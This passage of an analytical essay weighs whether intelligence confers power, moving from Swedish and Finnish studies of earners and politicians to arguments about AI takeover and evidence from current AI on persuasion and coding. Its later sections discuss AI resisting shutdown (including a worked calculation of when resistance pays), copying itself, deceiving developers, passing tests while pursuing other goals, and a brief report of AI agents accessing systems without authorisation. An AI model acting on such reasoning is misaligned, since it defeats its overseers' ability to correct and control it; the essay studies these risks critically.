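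His measures of social skill were rough, and included how sociable people said they were. A later experiment he ran with Ben Weidmann gives better evidence. They randomly assigned each person to several teams and found that some people consistently made their teams do better than the members' individual skills predicted. These people were better at recognising emotions in photographs of eyes but did not have higher IQs.

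### Top earners in Sweden and Finland

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, tested whether the best-paid people are the cleverest. They used records of 59,387 Swedish men (Fortune, 2023) who had taken a compulsory test for military service at 18 or 19, and measured the men's earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. The test covered verbal understanding, technical comprehension, spatial ability and logic, according to CORDIS's *Do you make much more money than others because you're smarter?*

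Men with higher scores generally earned more. But above about €60,000 a year, the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, a score that roughly one man in six exceeds. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

Even a steady relationship between cognitive scores and pay can produce only a modest average score among top earners. Suppose that scores and pay both followed normal curves, with pay on a logarithmic scale, and had a correlation of 0.4. Men at the 90th percentile of pay would then have an average score 0.4 × 1.28, or 0.5, standard deviations above the mean, and men at the 99th would average 0.4 × 2.33, or 0.9. In the Swedish data, surprisingly, the average did not keep rising with pay.

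*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a very preliminary paper, found no plateau in test scores among top earners in Finland. It used similar military tests and the same age range for earnings as the Swedish study, with complete records for 336,000 men. Below the top tenth of earners, its graph looks almost the same as the Swedish one. In the top tenth, average scores rose even more steeply. The Finnish records replace every wage in the top 1 per cent with that group's median, which should have made a plateau more likely.

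Terviö could not explain the difference. He suggested that the two countries may divide owners' income between wages and profits differently, or that the Swedish men who later earned the most may not have tried hard on the test. So the plateau may be specific to Sweden or its data.

Even in Finland, scores overlapped widely between high and low earners. The best-paid 1 per cent had an average score at the 80th percentile, and 71 per cent of them scored below the highest of the nine grades. A man at the 10th percentile of pay who scored better than three quarters of the men at that pay level would have scored slightly above the median for men at the 80th percentile of pay.

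Keuschnigg and colleagues concluded that extreme success is more likely to come from family resources or luck than from ability. But a plateau in scores on one test doesn't show what mattered instead of cognitive ability. The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the study covered only cognitive skill, only men and only Sweden. Social skill is another obvious possible cause. In 2022, Per-Anders Edin and colleagues found that Swedish men's pay had come to depend more on non-cognitive skills, as scored by military psychologists, with the largest increase among the highest paid.

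### Councillors, mayors and members of parliament

Political office gives people powers that high pay does not, such as raising taxes or closing a school. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same Swedish military tests to study people who hold office. It covers every candidate for local council or parliament between 1982 and 2010, over 200,000 people, about 50,000 of whom won seats. The test scores are only for men born between 1951 and 1980.

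Politicians scored higher than other men, and their average score rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament 0.84. Mayors scored the same on average as the heads of companies with 25 to 250 employees, although they earned much less. Doctors scored highest of the professions compared.

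Linköping University (2023) reports that, in Keuschnigg's study, differences in prestige among doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability, which seems to conflict with the previous finding. Both findings can be true if average cognitive scores differ between professions but don't rise with prestige.

Coming from a privileged family does not fully explain why politicians have high cognitive scores. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own brothers and found that the difference in scores was 70 per cent as large as the difference between politicians and the general population, so politicians did not share most of their advantage with their families. The fathers of councillors had almost the same range of incomes as the rest of the population, and those of mayors and members of parliament were nearly as representative.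 Doctors and the heads of large companies were much more likely to have rich fathers.

This is good evidence that Swedish parties, which decide the order of candidates on the ballot, favour able people from any background. The men took the tests years before most of them held office, so holding office could not have raised their scores. But politicians also scored higher for leadership, so the comparison can't show how much intelligence alone helped them. The leadership score is also not a pure measure of personality, because psychologists interviewed only men with at least an average cognitive score and saw each man's test results, school grades and muscular strength before the interview.

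Even within Swedish politics, higher scores don't always go with more power. Dal Bó and colleagues write that people commonly consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, yet members of parliament score higher. About one man in five scores above the average member of parliament. In Sweden that is roughly 700,000 men, far more than the 349 seats in parliament, many of which women hold.

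Family can matter more in other democracies. In 2009 Ernesto Dal Bó and two colleagues compared members of the US Congress who narrowly won or lost their first attempt at re-election. The winners were more likely to have relatives who later entered Congress. Since luck decides many close elections, this suggests that holding office itself helps a politician's family gain power.

### Schooling, luck, inheritance and ownership

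Test scores, schooling and earnings are related but far from interchangeable. Among Swedish men, Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between years of schooling and cognitive scores, so each accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. They also compared each man's earnings with those of others of the same age, education level, sector and municipality. These relative earnings had a correlation of only 0.17 with cognitive scores, which therefore account for about 3 per cent of their variation. The second correlation understates the total effect of intelligence on earnings, because cleverer men also get more schooling and enter better-paid sectors.

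Schooling in turn raises some test scores. Swedish men had taken the military test on nearly random dates, so some had spent more days at school than others of the same age. In 2015 Magnus Carlsson and colleagues used this variation to show that ten extra school days raised scores in vocabulary and technical comprehension by about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, but not scores in logic or spatial reasoning. At that rate, a school year of 180 days would add almost a fifth of a standard deviation to the first two. The Swedish test therefore partly measures knowledge that people have acquired from others.

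Luck is harder to measure, but the year a person graduates is a fairly clean example, since a recession does not make graduates less able. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found in 2012 that Canadian men who left college in a typical recession at first earned about 9 per cent less than those who graduated in better times, and took about ten years to catch up.

Wealth is less closely tied to intelligence than wages are. In a 2007 study of Americans in their forties, Jay Zagorsky found that people with higher intelligence test scores had higher incomes, but he found no clear relationship between scores and wealth after controlling for other characteristics. Sandra Black and colleagues (2020) studied Swedish adoptees to separate the effects of birth and upbringing. Even before the adoptees had inherited anything, their wealth was more closely related to their adoptive parents' wealth than to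 their biological parents'. Adoptees get their genes from their biological parents, so inherited ability is unlikely to be the main reason wealth runs in families.

Ownership also gives people power that does not depend on how well they do any job. Swedish law lets companies issue some shares with ten votes each and others with one. If a family owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and only those 10 carry ten votes each, it has 100 of the 190 votes. The family can then choose most of the board, which appoints the chief executive, while owning a tenth of the capital.

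## The argument from human dominance to machine power

Writers who think that machines may become powerful usually start from the gap in intelligence between people and gorillas, and argue that machines could one day have the kind of advantage over people that people now have over gorillas. That gap is much wider than the differences in intelligence between people, which are often too small to decide who has power. A family, for example, can control a company without being smarter than its employees.

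### From Butler to Yudkowsky and Soares

Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer and later a novelist, made a similar comparison in *Darwin among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, which had developed from the lever to the steamship much faster than any animal had evolved. He thought the "self-acting power" people were giving machines would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They would live fairly comfortably, because machines would need them to supply fuel, make repairs and build new machines. The letter is satirical in tone and ends with a call to destroy every machine.

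Almost ninety years later, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a talk for BBC radio called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He predicted that thinking machines would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected them to take control eventually, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing as saying, also in 1951, that people should feel "greatly humbled" as a species even if they kept machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

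In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, described how machines might quickly overtake people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He also forecast that somebody would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century, a prediction quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, but nobody did. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine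 early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

*The Power of Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, draws its evidence from prehistory. No species had ever won the arms race between predators and prey outright. An observer would have dismissed early humans, who were soft, unarmed and unable to make a fire hot enough to melt metal. Their descendants built nuclear weapons and learned to alter DNA. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake as the observer when they say that an AI can do nothing interesting over the internet until somebody builds it a body.

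The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, restates his reasoning as numbered propositions. One is that a system far enough ahead of others in intelligence will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and determine the fate of the world. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the comparison its usual name, the gorilla problem, in *Human Compatible* (2019). *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the passage, in which Russell says that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage and that gorillas now have only the future humans allow them.

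Later versions of the argument include more about why machines and people might come into conflict. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between states will favour AI systems that gain power and deceive people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers cannot reliably choose a superintelligence's goals with methods like today's, and that people would lose any conflict with it.

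### The premises

Most of these versions share four premises:

1. Humans control the fate of other species because of their cognitive abilities.
2. Machines could gain a cognitive advantage over humans that is of the same kind and larger.
3. Such an advantage would give machines comparable power over humans.
4. Machines might use that power against human interests.

The last premise is about goals, and the others are about ability. A machine could be capable of ruling people but have no tendency to do so. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* similarly lists three conditions for a disaster, only the first of which is about intelligence: a system at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, a goal that conflicts with the preferences of almost everyone, and no way to change the goal or shut the system down.

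The argument also assumes that the machines, rather than their owners, would hold the power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) divides expert opinion partly on this question. Some experts expect the first country or company with superintelligence to dominate all the others. Others expect humans to lose control of it, and a third group doubts that AI will transform the world enough for either to happen. If the operators keep control, they hold the power, as they do with a guided missile. The gorilla problem would not describe that outcome, though it could still be terrible for everyone else.

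### A single case

Campanella (2024) restates the gorilla problem in a commentary and moves directly from bigger brains to "effective world domination". *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a discussion on an internet forum, begins by objecting that chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards but don't control what happens to leopards, which quite often kill them. The opening post finds no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area dominates the rest. Joseph Carlsmith makes the same point about mice in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and judges the comparison between species "suggestive, but far from airtight". Mammals with larger brains for their size also tend to live at lower densities, which supports this point.

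Human control also varies by species, and is much more thorough over large animals that breed slowly than over small ones that breed fast. Mountain gorillas increased from roughly 600 in the late 1980s to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them, so their fate depends on human choices. People have tried for centuries to get rid of rats and mosquitoes, but have mostly failed. People are large and breed slowly too, but unlike gorillas they can change their defences without waiting for evolution.

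The usual answer is that ability matters little until it passes a threshold. Contributors to the forum discussion suggest several possible thresholds, including having weapons better than any animal's, storing food, and passing on knowledge reliably. Chimpanzees and leopards would both be below the threshold, so comparing them would reveal little about what happens when one side is above it.

This answer supports the first premise but weakens the second. If humans dominate because they crossed a threshold, a machine that is better at the same things might gain only a moderate advantage. To have the kind of power over humans that humans have over gorillas, it would need to cross another threshold, and nobody knows whether one exists. However, showing that the danger is possible doesn't require a general law. Humans gained control over many other species largely through what they could think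 and teach. This single case shows that such a thing can happen, though it is a very poor basis for estimating how often.

### Culture, copying and the written record

The evidence from Arctic explorers and lost kayaks suggests another objection, which is that if human power rests on knowledge no individual could work out, a cleverer individual would not necessarily be much more powerful. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion, the writer David Chapman says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that their power grew through cultural evolution without any increase in innate intelligence. He overstates the early weakness, since people with stone tools had already settled several continents and probably helped wipe out many large animals. But he is right that the later increases in human power came without larger brains.

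The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, mainly on Hanson's blog, and their exchange later became a book with contributions from others. Yudkowsky emphasized how a mind is built. He argued that natural selection had worked on hominin brains at a fairly steady pace, but that later improvements had brought much larger practical gains than earlier ones. He inferred that better designs for machine minds might also bring disproportionately large gains, and that a single system that learned to improve its own design could overtake the rest of the world in a short time.

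Hanson thought that a mind is useful mostly because it knows a huge amount, and that this knowledge accumulates in many places and spreads by trade and imitation. He regarded the sharing of innovations as the important change in human history. When farming and industry arrived, the places that started first gained a lead, but others copied them, and no single village or factory took over the world. He expected machine intelligence to arrive similarly, through small improvements from many firms.

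The training of current AI systems partly supports Hanson, because it makes their abilities depend on culture, as a person's do. Developers train large language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models begin with much of the knowledge that people have accumulated. One contributor to the forum discussion notes that somebody with the same computers and code in 1950 could not have done much with them, because there was no internet to learn from.

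But this also makes the culture objection less reassuring. A machine doesn't have to repeat 300,000 years of discovery if it can read the results. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while copying a program may take minutes, and every copy starts with what the original had learned. The Polar Inuit lost their kayaks when too many of the people who could build them died, but a program's developers can guard against a similar loss by keeping a backup.

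However, much human skill, such as judging when a seal is under the ice or when a weld is sound, is never fully written down. Systems that learn mainly from text will miss some of it unless they also learn from video, instruments or practice.

One contributor to the forum discussion claims that machines can't surpass humans the way humans surpass chimpanzees. He argues that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, and humans already do, so machines could only do it faster. Another contributor answers by imagining that he woke for only one day each month while everyone else carried on as usual. He thinks he would be overwhelmed after a few of those days. He would still have language and reason, so a difference in speed alone can leave someone unable to take part. He admits that the comparison works only if most of the world's activity runs at the higher speed.

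Hanson doubted that one machine would take over, but he expected machines as a group to eventually do most of the work. People could lose power to an economy full of competing machines even if no single machine were dominant.

### How large the cognitive advantage might be

Bostrom gave physical reasons to expect a large gap, and Carlsmith repeats his figures. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can run about two billion cycles a second, some ten million times as many. Signals in the brain travel at up to a few hundred metres a second, and light in a cable is about a million times faster. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

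These ratios compare individual components. They don't imply that a machine would think ten million times as fast as a person, because about 100 billion neurons work at the same time in a brain, and one processor cycle does far less than a thought. The figures show only that the limits on brains don't apply to minds in general. This makes the second premise plausible but doesn't establish how big the difference would be.

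Some critics reply that there is no single scale on which a machine could be "more" intelligent. Klotz, for example, ties the value of intelligence to the situations a creature meets. Carlsmith accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but doesn't think this rules out comparison. Houses also vary in many respects, and most people would still rather live in a mansion than a shack. His answer works if machines become better at almost everything. If they become much better at some tasks but stay worse at others, the outcome depends on which tasks matter in a struggle for power.

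### Property, police and off switches

When hominins started making weapons, no other species owned land, kept police or could understand their plans. Machines, by contrast, would start in a world where people own the factories, power stations and bank accounts, command the armies and make the laws. MIRI argues in its essay that the first humans had neither guns nor money, and that intelligence produced both. This is its reply to people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or who ask where an AI would get money.

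The reply is correct about where guns came from, but *Homo sapiens* took almost 300,000 years and the contributions of a great many people to invent them, while an unarmed genius facing a gun has only a few seconds. The essay is right that money depends on belief, but this could help either machines or humans. A machine that earned or stole money online could pay people to do physical work for it, but people could also refuse its payments or freeze its accounts once they knew what it was doing.

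Hendrycks describes how machines could gain assets without force. In his hypothetical example, a company uses an AI to produce advertisements and checks the results carefully. After a year without serious mistakes, the company stops checking and gives the system broader tasks. Later it gives the system bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the authority to hire and fire. Each step saves money, and firms that hold back lose business to competitors that don't. People still nominally own everything, but they no longer make the decisions.

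An owner who can dismiss a manager keeps some power even after delegating every decision, so much depends on whether the company could take the authority back. Butler saw this difficulty in 1863, when he wrote that if people could not destroy their machines, this would prove that their servitude had already begun. A hospital that can't run for a day without its computers, for example, will not readily switch them off.

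Russell argues that people who would rely on an off switch assume a superintelligent machine would be too stupid to think of it. He is right that a capable planner would foresee an attempt to switch it off, but foresight helps the machine only if it can also act, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or persuading somebody not to use the switch.

A machine might also find human allies. Amadori and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which compares a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The conquistadors won with the help of tens of thousands of Indigenous allies and an epidemic. A machine in Cortés's position would need people who expected to gain by helping it. Judging by history, such people would not be hard to find, but they would have their own aims.

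### When the cleverer side can lose

A contributor to the forum discussion argues that most real conflicts differ from chess because both sides can lose badly, and uses the game of Chicken to show what follows from this. Many people picture a contest with a superintelligence as something like chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the better player nearly always wins.

One side in a conflict can sometimes win by giving up its own options, which takes very little intelligence. Imagine two drivers racing towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, both may die. If one driver lets the other see him lock his steering wheel, the other driver's best move is to swerve, however clever he is. During the Cold War, some strategists recommended automatic retaliation for the same reason.

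A weaker side that can credibly threaten great damage often gets concessions from a stronger one. Gorillas can't make such a threat against people, but people could make one against a superintelligence as long as it depended on power stations and chip factories they could destroy. The superintelligence might still commit first to not backing down, or foresee the standoff and avoid it.

### Waiting for results

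Thinking quickly doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. A drug trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years, whoever designs it. Let w be the share of a project's time that people spend waiting for physical results, and let s be how many times faster the thinking becomes. If nothing else changes, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If waiting takes 60 per cent of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only about 1.7 times as fast. If waiting takes 10 per cent, the project can become at most ten times as fast. A machine's speed should therefore help most in fields such as mathematics and software, where a researcher can check most results on a computer, and least in fields such as medicine and farming.

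*Don't Fear the Reaper* makes a related objection to the intelligence explosion. It models a reasoner that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, and argues that such a system could improve its predictions only so far by rewriting its own program, and would need more data to improve them further.

Yudkowsky thinks that people greatly underestimate how much a good reasoner can learn from a little evidence. In a 2008 essay, he claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The history of general relativity partly supports his view. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit since 1859, but they lacked the idea that explained it until Einstein completed the theory in 1915. The theory also predicted, however, that the Sun would bend starlight by twice as much as Newton's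 physics implied, and astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to test that.

A very capable machine could thus reduce w by learning a lot from old data, choosing better experiments and running many of them at once, but it could not reduce w to zero. Slow experiments are a good reason to doubt that a machine would invent a range of new weapons in an afternoon, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could gain power by means that need no new science, such as fraud, persuasion or breaking into computers.

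### Narayanan and Kapoor on intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the step from advantage to power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think writers on superintelligence use the word "intelligence" too loosely, and that safety depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Their main evidence is a comparison between ancient and modern humans, who differ very little biologically even though modern humans can change the planet's climate. They argue that knowledge and technology made the difference, and that in this sense people today are already superintelligent compared with their ancestors.

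They conclude that an AI system doesn't become powerful just because it becomes more capable. Somebody has to give it access to money, machinery or other computers, and people can limit that access, monitor how the system uses it and withdraw it. They also doubt that firms would hand important decisions to a system that hadn't already proved reliable in less important ones. In their view, it is better to compare an AI with people who have AI tools of their own.

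The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs from a podcast interview. He expects that an AI trying to manipulate someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anybody to keep a lead. The assistants are a defence only if they are loyal to their users. If they have the same fault as the attacker, for instance because the same company trained them by the same method, having more of them doesn't help.

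Narayanan and Kapoor are right to separate intelligence from power, and most of the evidence about human societies supports this. Louis XIV was king at four, and the physicists who understood the atomic bomb did not decide how to use it. Their comparison with ancient humans shows that people with the same brain can have very different amounts of power, but it doesn't show that a better brain would add nothing. A chimpanzee given a modern laboratory still couldn't use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on people continuing to limit what AI systems can do, which Hendrycks expects competition to prevent. They disagree with him about how companies and governments will behave, and comparing humans with gorillas can't settle that.

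### Whether machines would want power

Pinker, who celebrates what intelligence has done for people in his account of the cognitive niche, doesn't draw the same conclusion about machines. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he says that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal and doesn't include any particular goal. He argues that humans often want to dominate others because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped them, and that an engineer who designs a mind doesn't need to include that desire. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same argument in 2019. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a version by Michael Shermer, who says that most predictions of doom rest on a false analogy between human nature and computer nature.

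Most writers who warn about machine power agree that intelligence doesn't imply a wish to dominate. They argue that a machine could harm people without any such wish, because power is useful for nearly every goal. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. More money, computing power and influence would also help with most tasks. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones.

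*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) compares how powerful machines might treat people with how people treat other animals. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not out of any desire to enslave them. People hunted the sea mink to extinction, although nobody set out to exterminate it. Butler hoped that machines would depend on people and therefore treat them kindly. That kindness might last only as long as the dependence. For example, the number of working horses in America fell by almost nine tenths once tractors and trucks could do their work.

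Instrumental reasons to seek power don't apply to every machine. A chess program would win more games with more computers, but it never tries to get them, because its model of the world contains only a chessboard. Carlsmith therefore limits his argument to systems that plan using a model of the world that includes what they would gain from having power over people. He argues that companies have an incentive to build these systems because the systems are useful.

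Even a system of that kind has reason to resist its operators only when resisting gives it a better chance of reaching its goal than cooperating does. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes, so it succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it cooperates. Suppose also that if it tries to disable the switch and fails, it will certainly be shut down. Cooperation is the better plan if the attempt would work 80 per cent of the time, but resistance is better if it would work 95 per cent of the time. Because the system's goal is the same in both cases, good behaviour in a weak system is limited evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

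Designers could try to remove the incentive. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human decisions as evidence of it. Such a machine would let its operators switch it off, because their decision would suggest that it was about to do something they did not want. Nobody has shown how to make a very capable system reliably keep working this way.

Carlsmith regards human control over design as the most important difference between people and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees did not steer human evolution, while people will decide a great deal about the machines they build. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers control the training process but not its results. In their example, natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but the species it produced invented contraception. Training might likewise produce systems that do well in tests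 but pursue something else once they have more options.

Hendrycks adds that even if some developers succeed, selection may favour the ones who don't. AI systems vary, people copy the successful ones, and the next versions inherit their traits. He thinks a system told "don't get caught breaking the law" will usually outperform one told never to break it, because it has more options. Butler had noticed, however, that among machines, usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. That is closer to breeding dogs than to evolution in the wild, and breeders have made dogs much more obedient than wolves. Which comparison fits better depends on whether customers and regulators can detect harmful behaviour and refuse to pay for it. Such behaviour may be harder to detect in software than in dogs, because a company may not notice that its software is deceiving it.

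Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found that 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. The disagreements came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes, and rarely from disputes about current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

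In 2021, Carlsmith broke the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave his own probability for each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
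| Some systems will seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He called the original figure highly unstable. Doubling both of the 40 per cent entries would give about 21 per cent, and halving both would give a little over 1 per cent. Those entries concern how hard it is to control machines' goals and whether people could stop the machines, and the history of humans and other species provides very little evidence about either.

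## What present AI systems show about intelligence and power

AI systems in use in 2026 provide more direct evidence of how intelligence gives power than comparisons with gorillas do, because researchers can measure the effects of machine thinking on the outside world. These effects vary widely. AI has changed people's minds more than expert human persuaders did, but it has had much less effect on the supply of finished software and even less on company earnings. Almost all of this evidence is about the power of people who own or use AI, because people chose the systems' goals.

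### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

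The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The debaters chose the issues, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted agreement | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
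| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI seems to have won mainly through speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its replies. The coaching made little difference to the debaters' results.

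At full speed, AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it was slowed down. Groups that made more claims persuaded more, and it hardly mattered whether the claims were true. Whether people felt lied to was also almost unrelated to the share of their partner's claims that were false. AI may therefore not need better judgement than people to out-persuade them.

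The setting probably helped AI. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and everyone was talking to a stranger. A friend, or someone speaking face to face, might be more persuasive.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

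Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation is therefore a poor way to change a country's opinions permanently. It could still matter just before an election, and a campaign can run far more AI conversations at once than its canvassers could hold.

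In 2026, AI agents also accessed external computer systems without authorisation, and developers then paused some training. Such unauthorised access is closer to machines holding power than persuading people on request is, but the pauses show that developers could still intervene.

### From code to finished software

Programmers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, and their work leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It examines autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that complete an assigned task alone. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

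| Stage of the work | Output after adopting the tools, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the figure for commits includes agents working alone. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that these agents cannot release software, so the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for them. Without those agents, commits rose by 140 per cent.

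The extra software has not attracted many users. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. Random assignment avoids this problem. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three experiments, covering 4,867 developers, in which companies gave autocomplete to a random subset. Those who used it completed about 26 per cent more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. This supports a real gain from the simplest kind of tool, but it can't confirm the much larger estimates for agents.

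### Why a fast machine can have a small effect

Demirer and colleagues think that people hold up the later stages, because somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. The earlier formula for projects that have to wait for experiments also covers this kind of bottleneck. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law. If f is the share of a job that becomes s times faster, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

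Suppose thinking takes 40 hours of a 100-hour job and becomes 100 times faster. The thinking now takes 0.4 hours, but the other work still takes 60. The whole job takes 60.4 hours, so it gets done only about 1.66 times as fast.

| Share of the job that speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
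| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the first row, making 40 per cent of the job 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster hardly increases the total speed-up. Extending the tenfold improvement from 40 to 95 per cent of the job more than quadruples it. A system that learned to review and test code, as well as write it, could remove several bottlenecks at once, so small gains today are weak evidence that gains will stay small.

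The formula also assumes that nobody reorganises the job. When American factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, many kept the old layout, with one large motor turning shafts throughout the building, and gained little. Productivity rose much more once factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work, a change that took decades.

Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which extra human effort can partly make up for a shortage of code, and the reverse. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that each is useless without a fixed amount of the other. With equal weights, which are only for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

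output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work that AI supplies and H is the human effort that follows, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of A would raise output by only 26 per cent.

### Company earnings

Businesses show a similar gap between what AI does for a worker and what it does for the company. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Eighty per cent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of organisations using AI on a large scale rose from 38 to 44 per cent.

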